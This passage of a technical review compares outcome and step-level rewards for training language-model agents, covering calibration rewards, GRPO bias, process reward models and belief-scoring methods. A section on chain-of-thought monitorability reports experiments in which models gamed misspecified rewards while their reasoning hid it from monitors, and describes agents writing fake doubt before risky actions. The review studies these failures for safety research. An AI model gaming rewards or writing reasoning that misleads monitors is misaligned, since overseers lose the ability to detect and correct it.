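Letting the agent gather its own data doesn't remove the problem either. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that explore can learn from a polynomial number of samples, again under a coverage condition. But it also gives a two-step problem where the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward, while learning from step rewards is easy.

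In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argues that the final result carries exponentially less information about a step the earlier it comes. The rate of decline depends on how quickly later steps blur the difference between good and bad earlier ones. In one example, a factory process has 50 stages and 10,000 finished items to test. Final tests can assess only about the last 47 stages if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, but all 50 if each preserves 90%. Sampling more rollouts of the same task helps only to a limited extent, because if their results have a correlation of 0.2, any number of them give no more information than five independent ones.

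Real agents are usually far from the worst case. A model that completes one attempt in five supplies plenty of successes to learn from, and an agent can often undo a mistake in a repair. The theory therefore supports outcome feedback for tasks of moderate length that the agent sometimes completes, but offers much less support for using it on long tasks that almost always fail.

### Paying for honest confidence

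More data doesn't help if the reward ignores confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between $q$ and that 1 or 0.

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

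$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

where the right-hand side comes from multiplying out the brackets. The term $(q-p)^2$ is a penalty for misreporting. It vanishes when $q = p$, so the expected reward is greatest there and equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a model that reports 50% confidence earns 0.75 when right and −0.25 when wrong, an average of 0.25. If it reports 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0. An ordinary correctness reward averages 0.5 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

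RLCR scores the model's stated confidence in its answer, which puts it on the border between outcome and process feedback. But the stated confidence is part of the final output, and the trainer needs only the answer key to score it.

The correctness term has to outweigh anything the model could gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Such an answer, with a stated confidence of 0, gets a perfect Brier score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

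Adding 1 for correctness is enough because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The log score, another proper scoring rule, has no such limit. For a stated confidence $q$, its penalty is $-\ln q$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. A bigger bonus for correctness limits the problem to answers that are less likely to be right but never removes it.

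The collapse happened in a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options. The log-score version gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the Brier-score version got 34.4% right with an expected calibration error of 0.02. On real questions, the log-score version didn't collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier-score version.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

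| Training task | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
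| Mathematics | none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the training tasks and greatly improved calibration. After ordinary correctness training, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR's gains were uneven, however. On mathematics, the separate confidence model distinguished right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, and on unfamiliar tasks RLCR's ECE was still 0.21 to 0.25. In repeats of the HotpotQA experiment with two other models, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

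Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that its models write before stating a confidence. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis still reached 0.09.

### Overconfidence from a division

A reward that favors honest probabilities can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the log score as the reward to train models to predict random outcomes, where the best prediction may be 70% however much the model reasons.

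In a synthetic test, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. GRPO pushed predictions to 99% wherever the true rate was above one half and to 1% wherever it was below. Predictions stayed calibrated under PPO and under RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. They also stayed calibrated under GRPO once the researchers removed the step that divides by the group's standard deviation.

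They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real gene-editing experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given cell trait.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, gene editing | AUROC, gene editing | Accuracy, gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
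| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

A simple calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 70%, half the rollouts in a group predict 70%, and the other half predict 90%. This example uses the Brier score because the numbers are easier than with the log score, and the conclusion is the same.

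| Observed result | Chance | Reward for saying 70% | Reward for saying 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The honest prediction scores higher on average, so without the division, training mildly discourages the 90% prediction. The 90% prediction scores slightly better seven times in ten and much worse the other three. The division removes this difference in size and leaves only which prediction did better, so training favors the 90% prediction. Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias reinforces itself, because it grows as the predictions become more extreme. Their calculations give a similar bias for the Brier score, although they trained models only with the log score.

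Damani and colleagues had already dropped the division from their version of GRPO, apparently for the correctness reward as well as for RLCR. If so, the division can't explain why their correctness-trained models were overconfident. The simpler cause is that the reward didn't take confidence into account.

The division also accounts for some of the noise in the earlier example of a bug with two possible causes. When both guesses were lucky, it turned the small penalty for testing into an advantage of −1. Without the division, the advantage for testing would be −0.025 when both guesses are lucky and +0.475 when both fail. Part of the apparent weakness of outcome feedback therefore came from GRPO.

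It is less clear how far this extends to agents. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, generalises the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. Its proof covers only how the agent reports a probability after gathering information, not whether the complete agent is calibrated. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division was harmful when rewards were noisy and frequent, but made almost no difference when they were sparse and noise-free, as with a reliable test suite. But according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest tasks even when rewards are pass/fail.

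### What a richer outcome leaves out

An outcome reward can score handovers and failures as well as successes, so nobody has to label each escalation as right or wrong. Under the earlier rewards of 1 for a completed repair, 0.6 for a handover and 0 for a failure, the agent should carry on alone only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed repair scores −1 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 80%.

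Rewarding honest confidence also strengthens the incentive to spend time checking, even though the reward never scores the decision to check. In the two-cause example, the penalty for testing made submitting at once worthwhile only above 95% confidence. Under RLCR, submitting at once with honest confidence has an expected reward of $p^2$ instead of $p$, so the threshold rises to about 97.5%. For an agent split evenly between the two causes, the gain from testing rises from 0.45 to 0.70.

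However, fixed rewards for answering and abstaining teach a model a threshold rather than a graded sense of confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. When they made it answer every question and state its confidence, its accuracy matched RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31. They suspect such a reward also discourages the model from attempting hard questions it could have learned to solve. The poor ECE may not matter much if a developer only wants an agent that abstains when its confidence is below 50%, but it does matter when the right threshold varies between users or tasks.

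None of these rewards scores the agent's beliefs partway through a task. Suppose an agent says at step 10 that it is 90% sure the cache is at fault, when the evidence supports only 50%. It works on the cache for 20 steps, realizes the fault is in the time zone, fixes that, and ends 95% sure of its answer, which the evidence supports. RLCR rewards the final estimate and doesn't score the one at step 10. A time penalty lowers the total reward, but GRPO spreads that reduction over every step of the rollout, including those where the agent corrected itself.

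A trainer could ask the agent for its probability of success at every step and score each estimate against the final result. That would still use only outcomes, but it would test the agent's forecast of success, when the belief that needs testing is its diagnosis of the problem. An agent may be right that it will eventually fix a bug while being badly wrong about where the bug is.

Outcome training can teach a model to notice bad steps that nobody labelled. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning, a label for each step and a final verdict, but its reward depended only on the verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, its score for locating the first error in mathematical work rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

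On agent runs, the same method only raised accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues say the gain was smaller because agents often fail through missing actions, thin evidence or unproductive exploration, with no single step that is clearly invalid. Many of these are control failures, such as skipping a check or answering too soon.

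## The case for caution about step-level feedback

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that labelling the steps of an agent's run is hard, and sceptics argue that step labels are often wrong. They also worry that rewarding a model's written reasoning may make that reasoning a less accurate record of how the model decides.

### What a sampled label measures

Because human labels are expensive, developers often label steps by sampling continuations from them. If a model completes a solution eight times from step 5 and reaches the right answer six times, step 5 gets a label of 0.75. A process reward model then learns to predict such labels from the text, so it can score new steps without more sampling.

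With only a few continuations, the labels are noisy. If the true chance of success is 5%, eight continuations will all fail about two thirds of the time, and the label will be 0.

More sampling reduces this noise, but the label still measures how likely the model is to succeed after the step. That makes it a poor measure of correctness, because a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually notices and corrects it, and a sound step gets a low one if the model can't handle what comes next. The label is better suited to some control decisions, such as whether to backtrack or hand over, because these do depend on the agent's chance of success.

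But those prospects are specific to the model that wrote the continuations. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error into two parts. If $r$ is the score, $q_1$ the success rate of the model that supplied the labels, and $q_2$ the success rate of the model now doing the work, then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

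Suppose a strong model would complete a half-finished proof 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, and a process reward model trained on the strong model's attempts gives the proof a score of 0.85. For the weak model, that score is 0.55 too high. Only 0.05 of the error comes from imperfect learning, so better training on the same labels would barely help. If the weak model used this score to decide whether to ask for help, it would carry on with a proof it would probably fail to finish. A model in training also keeps changing, so labels sampled from an early version gradually stop applying to it.

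### How far off the scores are

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured this error on mathematics problems. Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to problems from MATH500, a standard benchmark, and AIME, a harder American competition. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, scored partial solutions, and the researchers compared these scores with the share of sampled continuations that succeeded. The table gives the expected calibration error for four of the six models, before and after the paper's proposed correction.

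| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. Park and colleagues say the errors are worst for weak models and hard problems. The MATH500 column fits this, but on AIME the largest error belongs to R1-Qwen-7B, which solved more of those problems than the other five models. Perhaps its reasoning looks convincing even when it leads to a wrong answer.

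Some error was unavoidable, because the process reward model gets no information about which model will finish the solution. Miscalibration also doesn't always matter. Adding 0.2 to every score wouldn't change which solution ranks best, and GRPO's comparison within a group would cancel out the shift. But the shift would matter for a rule such as "backtrack if the chance of success is below 30%".

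The correction uses quantile regression. Park and colleagues replaced the output layer of the process reward model with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the value that the true rate falls below only 10% of the time. They trained it on sampled continuations from 500 further problems. For a predicted quantile $r$ and an observed success rate $p$, the loss at level $\beta$ is

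$$\beta \max(0, p - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0, r - p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so training favors cautious predictions. This worked better than standard corrections such as temperature scaling, which adjust all scores by the same rule regardless of the type of question or the position of the step.

The AIME gains look better than they are, because a method can be well calibrated by always predicting the average success rate. Llama-3.2-1B solved under 1% of the AIME problems, so a correction could reach a calibration score of 0.004 by predicting failure almost every time.

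### Deciding how many attempts to make

Calibrated scores can guide at least one control decision, which is how many times to attempt a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, a problem with $p = 0.5$ needs 7 attempts and one with $p = 0.1$ needs 44. If the process reward model reports 0.9 when the true figure is 0.1, the formula gives 2 attempts, which have only a 19% chance of including a success.

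Park and colleagues used the cautious 10% quantile for $p$ and allowed at most 64 attempts. On MATH500, this used 23% to 64% as many attempts as a fixed budget of 64, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. With uncorrected scores, the system nearly always stopped after one attempt and lost almost all the benefit of sampling. On AIME, the corrected system used 91% to 100% of the budget, so it saved little.

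The system uses the most compute on the problems it is least likely to solve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it could instead abstain or pass these problems to a stronger model. That may be a better use of a low score, but they didn't test it.

### Newer corrections

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so the predicted 60% quantile can come out below the 50% one, which makes no sense. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, which turns one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For distributions over single numbers, this preserves the order of the values, so the quantiles can't cross. A user can also ask for any quantile without retraining.

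Ma and colleagues' method cut the expected calibration error by an average of 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for their own version of quantile regression. The MATH500 figures include problems used in training, so the AIME figures are more informative. The paper's uncorrected errors also differ from those of Park and colleagues, so results can't be compared across the two papers. R1-Qwen-7B's calibration error on AIME was still 0.42 after correction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover useful estimates when the process reward model ranks solutions badly.

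Qiao and colleagues instead train a group of scorers on top of one language model. A second network learns which scorers to rely on for a given partial solution, and a final adjustment gives more weight to the lower scores. On four benchmarks that combine images and text, the method reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. Accuracy when choosing the best of 16 answers by score rose from 54.96% to 56.50%. The final adjustment lowers scores without any information about which model wrote the solution. It should help when that model is weaker than the one that supplied the labels, but could make the scores too low for a stronger one.

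These corrections partly answer the objection, because they let developers make scores more accurate for a known model on problems similar to those they have sampled. But all three papers use the corrected scores to choose among a trained model's answers or decide how many to generate, and none trains a model on the scores. They also don't test agents that edit files or ask for help, only mathematical and visual reasoning, where a program or a judge model can easily check a final answer.

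### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding process reward models

A well-known case against training on step scores is DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It describes a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers on mathematics and coding problems. Without step labels, the model developed habits such as checking its own work and trying another approach.

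Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a process reward model "inevitably" learns to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. They found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They add that their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

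The objection that steps are hard to define is weaker for agents, because each command or tool call is a natural step. Labeling also takes less work than it used to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and the model's own rollouts, so nobody has to label steps by hand.

The objection that models will exploit process rewards has held up better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers before judging them, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in a long run, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique many times. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first, which blocks this exploit but not others.

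DeepSeek's verdict is also weak evidence about agents. According to its report, the company had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering tasks because evaluations took too long. R1 still reasoned for too long on some simple questions, which suggests that outcome training hadn't fully taught it when to stop.

### Rewarding what the model writes

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they act or answer. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work and why it may stop working.

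When training rewards only the final answer, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good, so it may write down an intention that training would penalise in the answer. On hard enough tasks, current models also have to write out some of their reasoning, because they can't carry out a long series of dependent steps without using the text as working memory. They may still leave out the revealing part, or write it in a way that a reader doesn't understand.

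Rewarding an agent's reasoning may teach it to write whatever scores well, such as short reasoning, valid-looking steps or an approved style, even if this reflects its decisions less accurately. For example, if a trainer rewards an agent for expressing doubt before it runs a risky command, the agent can collect the reward by writing a sentence of doubt and then running the command anyway. Someone reading the transcript would think it had weighed the risk, even if it hadn't.

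Korbak and colleagues still see a case for supervising reasoning. They say that process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. A developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend. They also warn that outcome training can itself let reasoning drift away from readable language. DeepSeek had a version of this problem when R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so it added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

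Researchers have found that optimising a model against a monitor can produce reasoning that hides misbehaviour. Evidence from 2026 suggests that other rewards on reasoning can help or harm, depending on what they reinforce. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which reasoning became less transparent when the reward on it conflicted with the reward on the output.

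In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested conflicting rewards. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. A judge model rated how fully and legibly the reasoning explained the answer. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, so the length penalty had removed some of what a monitor needs.

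The researchers then rewarded reasoning that carried information about the output. The reward for each rollout was the log of a ratio between the probability of its output given its own reasoning and the average probability of that output given the reasoning from each rollout in the group. Suppose a one-word answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three rollouts. The average is 0.35, so the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the answer has probability 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0 because the reasoning carries no information about the answer.

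On the science questions, this recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. The method also penalises changes in how outputs follow from given reasoning, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively.

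*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on both the model's reasoning and its answer. Each prompt has an added influence and a target outcome. The model earns +4 if its answer reaches the target and its reasoning openly cites the influence, −2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. Disclosing the influence without reaching the target therefore lowers the reward. But a language model judges whether the reasoning counts as disclosure, so a trained model could still learn to write what that judge accepts.

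### Leaving the text unscored

Supporters of process feedback can reply that a trainer could score the agent's action against the evidence instead of scoring its text. Sin and colleagues do this with a reward that does not depend on the agent's stated belief. Scoring the action removes the direct incentive to write for the scorer, but training still changes the text.

If $z$ is the reasoning in a turn, $a$ the action and $x$ everything that came before, the log-probability of the whole turn is

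$$\log \pi(z, a \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, z).$$

A standard update multiplies the gradient of the combined log-probability of the reasoning and the action by the advantage, so when a good action earns a positive advantage, both become more likely. If an agent writes a bad reason for running a test and the test turns out to be the right one, the agent becomes more likely to write that bad reason again. Averaged over many rollouts, training favors text that leads to rewarded actions, whether or not it explains them.

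Yan and Hewitt's experiment is a useful test of this reply. They based the reward only on the output, but their update covered every token of the reasoning. They trained three models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks where the models were rewarded for something other than what the task called for.

| Task | What the task called for | What the reward paid for | Outputs that gamed the reward |
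|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Scores for two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Gemini | 98% |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 62% |

A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the rollouts that gamed the reward. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt and the reward no longer conflicted, didn't make the models easier to monitor on average.

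This is good evidence that unscored text can fail to reveal a faulty reward. For instance, if an action score mistakenly favored early answers, an agent might write carefully about the need for more evidence and then answer anyway. But the experiment doesn't show that updating the text caused the failure, because it included no version that updated only the output. It also provides little evidence about what happens to the text when the action score is correct, since a model trained on the correct reward has no such gaming to reveal.

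A trainer could restrict the update to the action tokens. Anwar and colleagues similarly apply their information reward only to the reasoning and their penalty for changed behaviour only to the output. However, Korbak and colleagues point out that training on actions can still alter the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. Restricting the update might also make matters worse by teaching the agent to take better actions regardless of what it has just written, when the aim is for the reasoning to guide the action.

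Yan and Hewitt's remedy makes the reasoning more revealing. A language model compares high- and low-scoring rollouts and describes what the reward seems to favor. The researchers add this description to half the prompts during a new training run, then train the model to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still gamed the reward in 79% of outputs, down from 87%, so the remedy mostly exposes the gaming rather than preventing it. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task.

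*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that outcome training on checkable answers sometimes makes a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, depending on the training data. The gains didn't come from the model relying more on its written reasoning, so the text may become more informative to a monitor without having a greater effect on the answer.

Developers who intend to leave an agent's reasoning unscored can also score it by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical account by an AI safety organisation, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic reported the error for its Claude Mythos model, and it also affected two earlier models. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results,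 and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training. These precautions also make sense for an agent trained on action scores, because a rule against scoring its reasoning doesn't ensure that the reasoning stays informative.

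## Does feedback on each decision teach an agent when to stop?

Reinforcement learning can train agents to answer too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write software documentation, cites an earlier finding that search agents trained this way answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Developers can easily miss this because a run that settles early on one reading of a task can look coherent whether or not that reading is right, and the final answer doesn't show when the agent settled (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026). The most direct test of whether step-level feedback helps is a November 2026 experiment by Sin and colleagues. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), scores every choice between answering and looking further.

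### Where the score of −7.42 comes from

In the cups puzzle, a program called the "teacher" runs inside the simulator during training. It produces the scores of 0 for lifting a cup and −7.42 for guessing between the last two.

The simulator knows the rules of the puzzle, so it can use Bayes' rule to compute the exact posterior before every step. For a hidden answer $h$ and the evidence $E$ that the agent has gathered so far,

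$$P(h \mid E) = \frac{P(h)\,P(E \mid h)}{P(E)}.$$

In these puzzles, each observation is either certain or impossible under a given answer. The formula therefore eliminates the answers that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The teacher then values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, after discounting that chance by 2% for each step taken. It values a further step by averaging over what that step could reveal. With two cups left, answering now is right half the time and has a value of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Lifting a cup reveals the answer, so the agent can answer correctly one step later, which has a value of $\ln 0.98 \approx -0.02$.

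The teacher prefers the better option but leaves the other a small probability. It answers with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.69 + 0.02}{0.1}\right) \approx 0.0012, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where 0.1 sets how strongly it favours the better option. Half of that probability goes to each cup. An action's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of taking it, so answering "cup 4" scores $\ln 0.0006 \approx -7.42$. Lifting a cup has a probability of almost 1 and scores about 0. The object's true location never enters the calculation.

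The teacher also allows for the agent's errors by tracking how often the agent correctly identifies the most probable answer. If the agent often gets this wrong, the teacher assigns a lower value to answering and recommends gathering more evidence.

To train on these scores, RLVB samples 32 alternative turns from one point in an episode. It weights each turn by its score minus the average score of the others, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. All 32 turns start from the same evidence, so a turn gains or loses credit only for what the agent does next.

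Sin and colleagues also control which points the agent practises from. At first, the teacher's action replaces the agent's half the time, and some episodes open with random steps. As a result, the agent practises from well-explored positions it would rarely reach by itself.

### Results on three benchmarks

The experiment used three models that process images and text, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They were trained on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups and MineSweeper, and tested on new games of the same kinds.

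Two further benchmarks were not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window and has up to 35 moves to work out what the picture shows. In RoboQuest, a simulated robot searches kitchens and tests objects, for example by weighing parcels to find the odd one out. RoboQuest has too many possible states to compute a posterior, so it tests whether the skill carries over to tasks where the training signal can't be computed.

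The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 | |
| None, but the model states its belief before acting | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 | +3.8 |
| Imitation of the teacher's winning games | 28.4 | 17.1 | 38.4 | +2.4 |
| GRPO on outcomes | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 | −1.0 |
| PPO on outcomes | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 | −5.1 |
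| PPO on outcomes, plus a judge's score for beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 | +7.9 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 | +17.1 |

RLVB improved every model on every benchmark. Outcome training did little, partly because the agents rarely won. By the end of training, 19 to 53% of GRPO's groups, depending on the model, contained no winning episode, so the model learned nothing from them.

The trained agents did learn to wait, but nearly half of their answers were still premature. Sin and colleagues count an answer as premature if the evidence gives the most probable answer less than a 95% chance or, in RoboQuest, if the agent hasn't yet seen everything the task requires. The share of premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

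An agent could become more accurate by answering with more evidence or by making better use of the same evidence. To separate the two, the researchers write accuracy as

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_e f(e)\,a(e),$$

where $f(e)$ is the share of episodes in which the agent answers at evidence level $e$, and $a(e)$ is its accuracy at that level. On RoboQuest, the change in $f$ added 31.8 points and the change in $a$ added 0.3. On Pro-Worlds, the figures were +15.8 and −2.8, and on HiddenGames +26.7 and −8.5. The whole gain therefore came from answering later, with more evidence. The agents got no better at interpreting what they had seen, and they didn't choose more informative steps either.

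### Acting on beliefs without better beliefs

When the evidence was insufficient and the models had just listed several possibilities, they answered on 3 to 68% of turns before RLVB and 0.1 to 2.2% after.

The trained agents' beliefs did not become consistently more exact. On Pro-Worlds, the share of turns on which the stated belief matched the evidence fell by 5 to 8 points for all three models. But this comparison is slightly biased against RLVB, because the trained agents spend many turns at later positions that the original models rarely reach. At positions that both reach and where several answers are still possible, the trained agents' beliefs were more exact in every comparison. Monitoring therefore improved somewhat at comparable positions, but control improved much more.

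The trained agents follow their beliefs closely. On the three tabletop tasks (cups, lamps and sliding blocks), when an agent's stated belief had narrowed to a single answer, the agent gave an answer on 78.6% of turns if the evidence was sufficient and 78.5% if it wasn't. So an agent that misreads the evidence will usually act on the misreading. Wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%.

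To find out which part of the reward mattered, the researchers trained one of the 4-billion-parameter models with different combinations of scores.

| What the reward scored | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Stated belief only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |

Rewarding only the agent's stated belief failed, and adding that reward to the action score did more harm than good. The combined reward seems to have made the agent rely too heavily on its stated beliefs. On HiddenGames, when its belief named one answer, the agent answered on 98% of turns where the evidence also left only one answer and on 95% of turns where several were still possible. With the action score alone, those figures were 83% and 44%.

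Feedback on beliefs may still help when another signal trains the decision. In the main comparison, adding a judge's belief scores to PPO raised average accuracy by 13.0 points while the outcome reward was still training the actions. Stating a belief probably accounts for only a small part of that gain.

The judge was a language model that could see the hidden answer. RLVB beat this version of PPO by 9.3 points on average. On one model, RLVB also used 74 GPU-hours instead of 120 and avoided about 12,600 calls to the judge. However, the judge scored only beliefs, while RLVB scored actions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a judge would do if it scored each decision to answer or continue.

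### How much of the gain comes from the reward

The 18.1-point gap between RLVB and GRPO can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The RLVB agents stated their beliefs, practised from positions that the teacher had helped them reach, and learned from many alternatives at each position. The GRPO agents did none of this. No baseline combined an outcome reward with RLVB's way of sampling, which would have been a fairer test of outcome feedback.

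The outcome runs were also short, with 50 updates of 32 episodes each, or 1,600 attempts in total. Longer training or a stronger starting model might have produced enough wins to learn from. I still expect the decision score to help, given how rarely these models won, but how much is uncertain.

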